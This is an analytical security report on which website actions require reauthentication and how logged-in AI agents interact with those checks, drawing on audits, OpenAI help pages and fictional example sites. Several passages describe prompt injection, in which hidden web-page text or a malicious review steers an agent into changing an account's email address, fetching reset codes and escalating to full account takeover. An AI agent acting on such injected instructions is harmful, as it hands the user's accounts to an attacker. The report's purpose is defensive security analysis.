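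Another finding involves a check that existed in the code but failed, a flaw that a walkthrough audit would almost certainly miss. When a user removed a second factor, Supabase's software was supposed to withdraw AAL2 status from sessions that had relied on that factor. Anthropic's *Factor-type string mismatch prevents session AAL downgrade* explains that the software looked for records labelled "phone" or "webauthn" but had stored them as "mfa/phone" and "mfa/webauthn". It therefore found nothing to delete, and the session regained AAL2 status the next time it renewed its token. An intruder already in such a session could keep passing any check that required AAL2, even after the owner had removed the factor.

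### Wikimedia's debate about recent logins

Wikimedia, whose sites include Wikipedia, has spent about eight years publicly debating which actions should require reauthentication, while most companies decide this in private. The discussion, *All security-sensitive MediaWiki functionality should require elevated security*, was still open in 2026. MediaWiki, the software behind the sites, can already require users to have logged in within a set number of minutes. An early proposal was to list the user rights that would trigger this check and require stronger proof of identity for more powerful rights.

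An early objection was that frequent prompts annoy people and train them to type their password whenever a page asks, which makes phishing easier. Another participant worried about the cost of supporting more than 5,000 privileged users who might lose access to their second factor. Others replied that reauthentication could be an ordinary password check, without a second factor.

The debate revived in 2026 after an incident involving a script and a staff account. Wikipedia editors with powerful rights rely heavily on user scripts, small programs that run inside their logged-in sessions, so a compromised script can act with all of an editor's rights. One participant argued that requiring a password would be enough to stop such a script, because user scripts do not run on the login page. Developers working on the change preferred passkeys because a script could show a fake login form on an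 ordinary page and collect the password, but could not reuse a passkey's response.

Passkeys also have drawbacks. One participant suggested giving a $150 keyboard to editors without a fingerprint reader, but another mentioned a skilled volunteer on the Russian Wikipedia who lives on $160 a month. Software passkeys would avoid the expense, but an editor who works on three computers and two phones still found them awkward.

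The existing check makes users repeat the full login, including the password and any second factor, which its developers consider unnecessary. They plan to simplify it and will very likely start with powerful staff accounts. They also have to decide how to handle bots, which edit through a programming interface and cannot use a fingerprint reader. Checking only website users would leave that interface unprotected, but extending the check to the interface could stop the bots from working. One participant understood that bots with separate passwords would be exempt.

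## What happens when AI agents meet these checks

Reauthentication stops an AI agent only if the agent cannot supply the required proof. Whether it can depends on both the website and the agent product. OpenAI makes agents that work in logged-in accounts in different ways, and it documents them in some detail. Its help pages describe how OpenAI designed the agents to behave, which is weaker evidence than a test, and other companies may set different rules.

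### Whose session the agent uses

Some agents work in the user's existing sessions. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an add-on that lets Codex, an agent for programming and other computer work, operate the user's own Chrome browser on sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. By default, Codex asks the user before it uses each new website. The user can permanently allow a site, or turn off these prompts for every site with a setting that OpenAI marks "Elevated Risk". Permission applies to a whole site, so the same permission covers reading an order and opening the account settings.

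Codex can also control a Mac's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's help page for this feature, *Computer Use*, warns that websites may treat the agent's clicks as the user's own, and advises users to stay present while the agent works on account, security, payment or credential settings. The feature cannot approve the Mac's own security prompts or log in as its administrator, but the page mentions no similar restriction for password prompts on websites.

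Other agents start without any logged-in sessions. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies. When it reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a form for her password and any second-factor code. Another model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The username and password go straight to the remote browser and not to the AI model. The agent can then reuse the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the cookies.

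The browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app also keeps its own sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs users to the Chrome extension for tasks that need an existing session.

An agent in a cloud browser probably triggers more risk-based prompts than one in the user's own browser, because it looks like a new machine in an unfamiliar place instead of sharing her device and network address. But the user may have to get through these prompts only once. When Gavazzi and colleagues copied cookies from an existing session to an unfamiliar machine, most of the sites that had blocked or challenged such a machine let it in.

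Websites can also block agents altogether. According to OpenAI, a site that works normally in the user's own browser may block the cloud browser, and each site decides whether to allow this traffic. Such a block doesn't check anyone's identity. An agent inside the user's own browser is presumably harder to detect.

### Checks by the website and checks by the maker

A website enforces reauthentication on its own server. If the check works, the server rejects the change until it receives proof of the user's identity, regardless of the agent's instructions. Agent products add their own checks, which are not visible to the website. If a user approves a hotel booking when prompted in the ChatGPT chat, the hotel's server receives an ordinary click.

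OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on its models, contains a detailed list of such checks. In the June 2026 version, some actions require the user to take over, others require her approval immediately beforehand, and for a third group she can give permission in her original request. The list was not written with account settings in mind, and it fits the seven sensitive actions unevenly:

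| Action | Rule in the guide |
|---|---|
| Changing the password | The user must take over for the final step |
| Deleting the account | Ask immediately before, as for any deletion of cloud data |
| Adding a passkey | Not named, but probably a change to "persistent access", so ask immediately before |
| Changing the second factor | Not named, but could count as a change to account permissions |
| Changing the email address | Not named, but typing contact information into a form requires consent |
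| Adding a payment method | Not named, but typing financial information into a form requires consent |
| Exporting data | Not named |

The guide is strictest about password changes, which websites already protect more consistently than any other action on the list. It is vaguer about email changes, where fewer websites appear to have a check and one added by the agent's maker would be more useful. It also tells developers to pause before any action that would create an external risk, so a careful developer would probably cover the actions it doesn't name. But this is advice, and an agent built by another company may not follow it.

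An agent that follows the guide can click through a website's "are you sure?" warnings with the user's permission. These warnings therefore give the user little protection against an agent's mistakes, though OpenAI's separate rule on deletions may still protect them.

OpenAI says the cloud browser in its consumer products asks the user in the chat before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. OpenAI's newest agents, called dots, keep working between conversations and can use this browser. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a news report based on OpenAI's help pages, reports that the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Xcelcor did not test this on an account.

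A user can approve a confirmation in the chat without proving their identity. Someone who had got into the user's ChatGPT account could presumably approve it too, and if the user's dot is logged in to a dozen websites, the intruder may be able to use those as well. Reauthentication at the websites would still stop an intruder who lacked the credentials.

Some of the maker's checks are also more reliable than others. A model trained to pause for confirmation may fail to do so, particularly if a web page contains hidden instructions meant to mislead it, a trick called prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledges that its defences reduce this risk but don't remove it. A developer can set a firmer limit in the program that passes the model's clicks to the browser, because that program can block an action whatever the model outputs. In the November 2026 version of OpenAI's guide, an example program for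 a fictional parcel-pickup page allows only screenshots and a left click on one control.

### How the maker's limits have moved

OpenAI has changed what its agents may do with logins several times in little more than a year. In October 2025, the agent mode in its Atlas browser could not use saved passwords or autofill, according to help text that software developer Willison quoted on his blog. Users could also run the agent logged out of all their accounts. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains.

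According to OpenAI's July 2026 help page, the cloud browser could save cookies but could not log in to websites. By August it could log in, and Notebookcheck, a technology news site, pointed out that OpenAI had documented the opposite shortly before. On 2 December, OpenAI let dots log in with a user's saved passwords once the user approved.

Atlas and the cloud browser are different products, so the differences between their rules don't show OpenAI gradually relaxing a single policy. But OpenAI did reverse its rule for the cloud browser within weeks. A website owner who had left email changes without reauthentication because agents couldn't log in would have had to follow OpenAI's help pages to learn that this had changed.

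### One password prompt, three ways to pass it

Suppose a customer of the fictional Larch Books asks an agent to check on an order. A malicious product review on the site tricks the agent into trying to change the account's email address, and Larch Books asks for the current password. How the password is entered determines what it shows about the customer's involvement.

**The agent stops and the customer types the password.** A correct password shows that someone who knows it took part, but not that the customer understood what she was approving. OpenAI's login form displays the website's address and a preview of the page, and she can inspect the live site. But if the page says only "Confirm your password", she may assume her session has expired and type it so the agent can continue checking the order. People make this kind of mistake without an agent too. For example, a participant in the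 2026 passkey study misunderstood LinkedIn's emailed code.

A recent-login window makes this worse. If the customer types her password so that the agent can log in, the agent can change the email address a few minutes later without another prompt or any involvement from her. On sites such as GitHub, where each sensitive action restarts the window, an agent could in principle keep it open indefinitely by performing such actions often enough.

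**A password manager fills in the password.** Dots can use logins from OpenAI's password manager, 1Password, or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks the saved login in the app, checks the website's address and gives approval, and OpenAI says the model never sees the password. A completed password prompt then shows that the user took part only if the manager asks for approval each time. If an earlier approval is enough, the manager can fill in the password while the user is away.

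OpenAI describes this as a way to log in, and its description leaves open whether a saved login can also be used for a later prompt in the account settings. A password manager might have trouble telling the two apart, because sites that follow the usual convention give the same hidden label, "current-password", to the password box on a login page and the old-password box on a password-change form. A manager can look for other clues, such as a new-password box beside it, but a page that asks only for the password offers few.

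Other agent makers face the same question. The launch image for 1Password's agent logins, introduced in October 2026, included the logos of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity (Ofonagoro, 2026, *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*). Keeping the password from the model is still useful, because a misled agent can't pass on a password it has never seen, but it doesn't show whether the user approved a particular change.

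**The agent already has the password.** The customer may have pasted it into the chat, or it may be in a document the agent can read. The agent can then type it in without her, so a correct password no longer shows that she took part. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords into a conversation, and according to Xcelcor, OpenAI's protections do not cover passwords that users paste anyway. Under OpenAI's developer guide, agents should use only sensitive data that the user has provided or authorised, and should confirm before typing it unless the user has already given specific consent. That rule might stop the agent, but Larch Books has no part in enforcing it.

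In all three cases, Larch Books receives the same password in the same field and has no direct way to tell who entered it. An auditor who recorded "current password" as the check for this action would be right each time.

### Codes and fingerprints

An emailed code raises the same problem if the agent can read the user's email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a malicious comment on a web page, with instructions for the agent to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to another site. OpenAI has safeguards against this but also advises users to connect only the apps a task requires. If a user has connected her mailbox, an emailed code may be a weaker check on the agent than a password it has never been given, though the code could easily be the stronger check against a former partner who knows the password.

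A fingerprint or face scan on the user's phone is harder for an agent to supply. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for Dots, the company's AI agents, to pay without access to the card details, with a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. At launch in November 2026, ChatGPT Wallet was available only to US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan.

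This is reauthentication by OpenAI rather than the shop. It probably doesn't apply when the agent pays with a card saved in the user's shop account, since that purchase doesn't use the wallet. The user would then depend on the confirmation in the chat and any check by the shop or bank. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more to their agents over time, so the wallet's check may change.

### Automating a password change

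Companies tried to change passwords for their users long before AI agents could operate a browser. Krause and colleagues report that Dashlane, a password manager, introduced one-click password changes in 2014. Dashlane moved the feature onto users' own devices in 2021, partly to cope with second factors and risk-based prompts. It dropped the feature in 2022 because changes to websites' forms kept breaking it.

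Their own 2024–25 audit measured several of the obstacles. At login, 19 of the 96 sites with a password-change form emailed a code because the attempt looked unusual, seven showed a CAPTCHA and two sent a text message. At least 68 of the 96 did none of these things. During the password change itself, five sites showed a CAPTCHA. In one, the researchers had to add up the faces of five dice and find the picture that matched a given total, several times over.

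Features that would help a program find and fill in the form were rare:

| Feature | Sites, out of 111 |
|---|---|
| Login boxes labelled correctly for password managers | 43 |
| Password-change boxes labelled correctly | 15 |
| Both sets labelled correctly | 9 |
| Standard address for the password-change page | 6 |
| Standard address that leads straight to the change form | 1 |
| A direct way for programs to change the password, without using the web page | 0 |

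In 2018, an Apple engineer proposed that every site use the same standard address for its password-change page, so that a browser or password manager could take the user there directly. Chrome, Safari and Edge support it, but few websites do. Of the six in the audit, two sent the researchers to the forgotten-password process and three to a general security page. Without the standard address, reaching the form took two to six steps, under menu names that differed from site to site.

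These obstacles hinder current AI agents less than they hindered Dashlane. OpenAI's models can work from screenshots, clicking and typing much as a person would, so they can find a password box even if its hidden label is missing or wrong. They still need the old password and any code the site sends. Whether an agent solves a CAPTCHA may now depend as much on its maker's rules as on the model's ability, because OpenAI's guide lists solving CAPTCHAs among the actions that require the user's approval.

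The audit didn't measure how often an agent would succeed, since people carried out every step. To measure this, researchers could give an agent accounts on sites with known checks, withhold the password in some runs and leave it where the agent could find it in others, and record whether the agent stopped, asked the user or passed the check. They would need to inspect the account afterwards as well as read the agent's report, because on 18 of the 96 sites the page gave no visible sign that the password had changed. One site returned the audit's researchers to its main page with a warning that the new password had not been set. An agent that took this for success might save the wrong password and lock its user out.

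The current-password field barely hinders a password manager, which already has the password. CAPTCHAs, second factors and emailed codes stop it because they require the user's attention. Krause and colleagues regard this as a trade-off, because the same measures also stop attackers who try stolen passwords in bulk.

Krause and colleagues recommend a standard way for password managers to change passwords directly. They suggest that a major browser such as Chrome could push websites to adopt it, as Chrome did with encrypted connections by marking sites without them "not secure". Dashlane drafted a simple version in 2021, in which the password manager would send the site the username, the old password and the new one. Krause and colleagues would keep second factors and risk-based checks, limit the number of attempts, and allow a change only when the user starts it. A website could enforce most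 of these conditions itself, but it would have to rely on the password manager to confirm that the user started the change, unless it also asked for something only the user could supply.

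## How uneven the coverage is and what an agent can do as a result

An AI agent in a logged-in account can do whatever the site leaves ungated, so its powers depend largely on which checks the site's developers happened to add. The table gathers the available counts, which come from different samples:

| Action | Study | Date | Sample | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the password | Krause and colleagues | September 2024 to February 2025 | 96 change forms on top-ranked sites | 80 (83%) had a current-password field |
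| Changing two-factor settings | Ghorbani Lyastani and colleagues | June to August 2021 | 85 sites with two-factor login | 47 or 48 (about 56%) |
| Changing the email address | Ghasemisharif and colleagues | Published in 2018 | 22 sites that had passwords and allowed the change | 7 (32%) |
| Adding a passkey | Daffalla and colleagues | February to July 2024 | 13 large services | 5 (38%) |
| Deleting the account | Rupp and colleagues | March 2020 | 62 services with a deletion option | Roughly 27 to 36 (44% to 58%) |
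| Deleting the account | Liu and colleagues | Apps from October 2021 rankings | 52 apps with self-service deletion | 22 (42%) |
| Exporting data | Pöhn and Gruschka | November 2023 | 7 large services | Between 1 and 5 |
| Adding a payment method | None found | | | |

The entropies are about 0.65 for password changes, 0.90 for email changes and 0.99 for two-factor settings. Password changes were therefore the most predictable, with most sites protecting them. Email changes were less predictable, and most sites left them unprotected. For two-factor settings, guessing whether a site protected them was little better than chance.

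The gap between password changes and the other actions is probably too large to be explained by differences between the samples. The order of the other actions is much less certain. Most accounts in the email test had no password for the site to ask for, and 22 sites is a small sample. Neither sample was random, but even if both had been, a result of 7 out of 22 would be compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 53%, which overlaps with the range of about 46% to 67% for 48 out of 85.

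Multiplying the rates is riskier still. The product of 0.83, 0.56 and 0.32 is about 0.15, but this estimates the share of sites that protect all three actions only if the rates apply to the same sites and a site with one check is no more likely than any other to have the next. The cluster of 30 sites that almost never verified or notified users in 2021 suggests that protections tend to be present or absent together. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from zero to 32%. It would be 32% if every site that protects email changes also protected the other two actions.

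### Thirteen banks, several actions

The closest thing to a test of several actions on one sample covers British banks, which the website audits largely left out. The consumer organisation Which? tested 13 current-account providers between September and November 2022 with help from the security company Red Maple Technologies. The testers scored each bank on login, encryption, account management, and navigation and logout.

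Virgin Money came last. Its customers could pay someone new, change their email address or edit an existing payee's details without any security check. Editing a payee may be the worst of the three, because an intruder could swap in his own account number and the customer might then send him the next payment. Virgin Money replied that some of the points reflected decisions to improve the user experience, and that "robust, multi-layered controls" remained in place.

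Which? published scores and selected faults, but not how many banks checked each action, so it is unclear how many of the other 12 checked all three. The only faults it names in how those 12 handled account changes are missing alerts. TSB sent none when someone made sensitive changes to an account, and Which? wanted Nationwide to start sending them for new payees, new passwords and new contact details.

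Which?'s *Online banking security put to the test* describes a repeat in January and February 2024, again with 13 providers. This time the testers combined new payees, password changes and edits to account details into one account-management score, worth a quarter of the total. NatWest's and Starling's websites received the full five stars for it. For a lower-scoring bank, the stars don't show which action lacked a check. That matters because a missing check on a new payee exposes the customer's money directly, while a missing check on contact details may matter only because of what it lets an intruder do next.

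At least one bank, Monzo, says it requires extra authentication for every sensitive action or payment. It said this in response to Which? ranking it last for app security in another round of tests, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Online banking customers are being left exposed to some worrying fraud risks*. If so, an agent with a Monzo session could read the account and do little else, whereas at Virgin Money in 2022 it could apparently have set up a payment to a stranger.

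### Working out effective authority

The simplest way to compare sites is by nominal coverage, the share of the listed sensitive actions that a site gates, with each action counted separately. This ignores what one action makes possible next. Effective authority is everything that someone holding the session can do without the account owner taking part, including those later steps. It takes four steps to work out:

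1. List the actions that the session allows without further proof.
2. Note what each of them supplies, such as a new passkey or an inbox that will receive reset links.
3. Add every gated action that the new credentials open.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing.

The procedure always ends, because the number of actions is finite and no round removes one from the list. The final list shows which actions an agent could reach. The agent couldn't necessarily perform all of them, and it would have to leave account deletion until last.

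Take two fictional photo-storage sites, Alder and Birch, whose customers have passwords but have not turned on a second factor. The table shows what each site asks a logged-in user for:

| Action | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the email address | Nothing | Password |
| Changing the password | Password | Password |
| Changing the second factor | Password | Nothing |
| Exporting the data | Password | Nothing |
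| Deleting the account | Password | Nothing |

Alder requires reauthentication for four of the five actions, twice as many as Birch, but none of the five is effectively protected because an agent can change the account's email address without reauthenticating. The agent can change it to an address that it, or whoever has misled it, can read, and then click "forgot password". Alder sends the reset link to the new address, and the link lets the agent choose a new password. The agent can then use that password to reauthenticate for the three remaining actions.

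On Birch, the agent can enrol a second factor, export the photographs and delete the account. None of these gives it the password or access to the owner's inbox, so the next round opens no further actions, and reauthentication still protects the other two of the five.

Several assumptions are doing the work here. Alder has to accept the new address at once and be willing to send a reset link there. The new password has to be enough for every gate, and the agent has to stay logged in after the reset or be able to log in again. The owner also has to remain unaware, or at least too slow to intervene. On Birch, the gates must refuse a code from the newly enrolled second factor, and the agent must have no access to the owner's email. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

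| Change to the example | Alder keeps | Birch keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The site sends a code to the old address before changing it | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| The agent can read the owner's existing inbox | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The gates also accept a code from a newly enrolled authenticator app | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The owner already has a second factor, and a reset requires it | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

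If Alder required a code sent to the old address before changing an account's email, the agent could not take its first step. That one check would take Alder from no effective protection to complete protection. Gating Birch's data export would take the same effort but would only raise its number of gated actions from two to three. If Alder only sent a notice to the old address, the agent could still change the email, though the owner might see the notice in time to reverse the change.

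A real example of the fourth row is GitHub, which accepts a passkey as proof before sensitive actions. If an agent can add a passkey without further proof soon after login, as testers could in 2024, it can use that passkey to pass the checks after the two-hour window closes. Google's seven-day wait before a new phone or security key counts as proof would delay an agent that tried this.

Nominal coverage is still useful for judging the risk of accidents. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions might click "delete account" on Birch and erase the account and everything in it, while on Alder it would reach a password prompt and probably stop. It is unlikely to change an email address, request a reset and choose a new password by mistake. Effective authority matters more when somebody is steering the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The agent then only has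 to change the email address. The attacker can request the reset from his own computer, where the confirmations built into the agent product don't apply.

### Is a reset link enough?

Alder loses all its protection because a link sent to the new inbox is enough to replace the password. In the 2018 tests by Ghasemisharif and colleagues, nine sites sent a reset link to an address the tester had just entered. Newer studies tested resets with the address already on file.

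Wang and colleagues tested 48 sites with passwords in 2024 and found that 43 (90%) let a user reset the password with only an emailed code or link. An earlier study by Li, Chen and colleagues, *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, found the same at 89.1% of 239 high-traffic sites. Neither study would have detected it if a site refused to send reset links to an address only a few days old.

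Turning on a second factor helps, though less than users might expect. In the 2024 study, 18 of the 33 sites that offered one still reset the password by email alone after the researchers had enabled it. The new password would not normally be enough to log in at those sites, but an agent that is already logged in doesn't need to log in again. What it can do with the new password depends on whether reauthentication inside the account requires the password, the second factor or both, which the study did not test.

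At six of the 33 sites, email access was enough even for a full login. Wang and colleagues show how this happens with a little logic. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and E for an emailed code. A site that requires both at login follows the rule

X ⇐ P ∧ E,

where the arrow means "is implied by" and ∧ means "and". If the site also resets the password by email, then P ⇐ E. Anyone with E can therefore obtain P, and the two rules together reduce to

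X ⇐ E.

On 12 of the 33 sites, someone could log in with only what is normally a second factor, counting texted codes and authenticator apps as well. Effective authority extends the same reasoning from logging in to everything a user can do afterwards.

A site can also remove a second factor because someone asks it to. For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues opened accounts on 71 sites in August and September 2022 and turned on a second factor. A week later they tried to get back in without it, while still having the password and access to the email inbox. If the site offered no automated way to do this, they wrote to its support staff, saying they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

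They recovered 37 of the 71 accounts and lost 30, and they were still waiting for answers from four companies when they submitted the paper. Access to the inbox was enough to recover 26 of the 37, including some where the second factor was itself an emailed code. The recovery rate was 52.1% by any means and 37% through email alone. Wang and colleagues cite this study but give 52.1% as the rate for email alone.

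Ten sites required the original second factor or the recovery method set up with it, and 13 asked for identity documents or similar evidence, which the researchers declined to send. The sample deliberately mixed 28 top-ranked, 27 random and 16 hand-picked sites, so the 37% figure is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

The safeguards at the more lenient sites tended to depend on the account's email inbox. Three sites removed the second factor after 3 to 14 days, during which they sent repeated warnings to the account's email address. Two business services asked the account's owner to approve the request. Because the researchers were the only user, the approval request went to the same inbox they had used to ask for help, and they approved it themselves. On a site like Alder, an agent that had already changed the email address would receive these messages instead of the owner.

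If an agent can read the owner's existing email, it can reset the password without changing the account's email address. Many people keep their webmail open in the browser they use for everything else.

### Notifications and logs in place of gates

A developer might reply that an email address can be changed back. If the site promptly notifies the owner and keeps a clear record, perhaps it doesn't need to ask every user for a password.

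Many sites don't keep such a record. In *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues examined 100 popular services between May 2024 and July 2025 for anything that would help a user notice someone else in the account, such as emailed alerts or lists of devices and past purchases. Twenty-nine services, including Booking.com and Flickr, had nothing. On the other 71, the researchers logged in from an "owner's" computer and an "intruder's" computer and compared what the owner could see. Six showed no information about the logins and four showed only dates or times. Including the 29 with nothing, that makes 39 services on which an owner would struggle to tell that a second device had logged in.

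Only 37 services sent any notification, and 30 of those did not send one for every login. These figures understate how often sites notify users of account changes, because the test consisted mainly of logins. Krause and colleagues received a notice after 62 of 96 password changes, so a site that doesn't send a notice about a login may well send one about a new password.

An agent in the user's own browser makes no new login, so even a flawless list of logins and devices would show only the owner's computer. A serial number, which the researchers rated as the most useful detail a log could contain, would also point to the owner. A log of what happened in the account would help more than a log of who connected. Thirty-one of the 100 services had a security log, which can record events such as a changed password or recovery address, but some of these logs listed very little. Yahoo's contained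 a single entry, from when the researchers opened the account.

An agent in a cloud browser should be easier to spot because its login comes from another machine. But the owner may recognise the login as the agent's, assume nothing is wrong and never check what the agent did.

Warnings also work only if people act on them. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) describes a study in which people received notices about their own logins and about logins that appeared malicious. Recipients recognised their own logins but needed more help to stop the malicious ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that around 80% of people took no protective step, such as resetting their password, after a suspicious notice.

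Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the inbox can delete the warnings, or turn them off, before the owner sees them. They advise sites not to send alerts through a channel also used for authentication. When an account's email address is changed, the site should at least notify the old address. Otherwise, an attacker who can change the address without reauthenticating will keep every later warning from reaching the owner.

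Acting on a warning can require the password. Reddit, for instance, requires further proof, such as the password, before a user can end all sessions. This check stops an intruder from logging the owner out, but an owner whose password the intruder has changed could not end the sessions either.

### Prompts that the audits did not trigger

The audits may also be too pessimistic, since they can miss prompts that a site reserves for unusual requests. In the 2024 bank tests, the Co-operative Bank was the only one of the 13 providers that let a researcher log in without a second factor from a laptop she had never used before. The bank said it relied on "device profiling and behavioural data" to add checks when needed. Which? could not test whether these hidden systems would have stopped a thief, and it marked the bank down.

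Hidden checks stop some attacks. Li and colleagues found that 92.5% of the sites they examined used email to reset passwords, but an attacker with access only to the inbox could take over accounts at just 81.1%. At the other sites with email resets, the attacker either lacked the username or would have had the unusual login blocked. However, only 46 of the 208 sites that Gavazzi and colleagues studied blocked or challenged their login from New Zealand. Such checks can hardly distinguish an agent in the user's own browser from the user, so the pessimistic results are probably closer to the truth for that agent.

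According to *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020), sites that use risk-based checks mostly send a code to the user's email address. Requiring a code before an email change would protect the account if the code went to the old address. After the change, codes go to the new address, so a site that requires a code for a data export but not for an email change may send it to an attacker who changed the address.

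### The same permission, different powers

An agent such as OpenAI's Codex asks for the same permission whether a site resembles Alder or Birch. If a user grants it on Alder, the agent can take over her account completely. On Birch, the agent can copy or destroy everything she has stored there, but it can't lock her out by changing the password. At a bank that requires reauthentication for every sensitive action, the agent may be able to do little more than read her statements.

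She can't easily tell these cases apart. Sites don't publish a list of which actions require reauthentication, and their help pages are unreliable. When Amft and colleagues compared 71 sites' instructions for recovering from a lost second factor with what happened in practice, none matched perfectly. Nine sites explicitly warned that the account would be lost but then let the researchers back in.

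She could test a site herself by trying to change her email address a day or two after logging in. If the site asks for her password or a code sent to her old inbox, it blocks the route that worked on Alder. The test takes a few minutes per site and might miss another route, such as adding a passkey without reauthentication.

The permission she gives an agent on one site can also change what it can do on another. Suppose she lets an agent use Birch in March and her webmail in June. In March it can carry out three of the five sensitive actions at Birch. From June it can carry out all five because it can open Birch's reset emails, even though Birch has changed nothing and her June permission was only for webmail.
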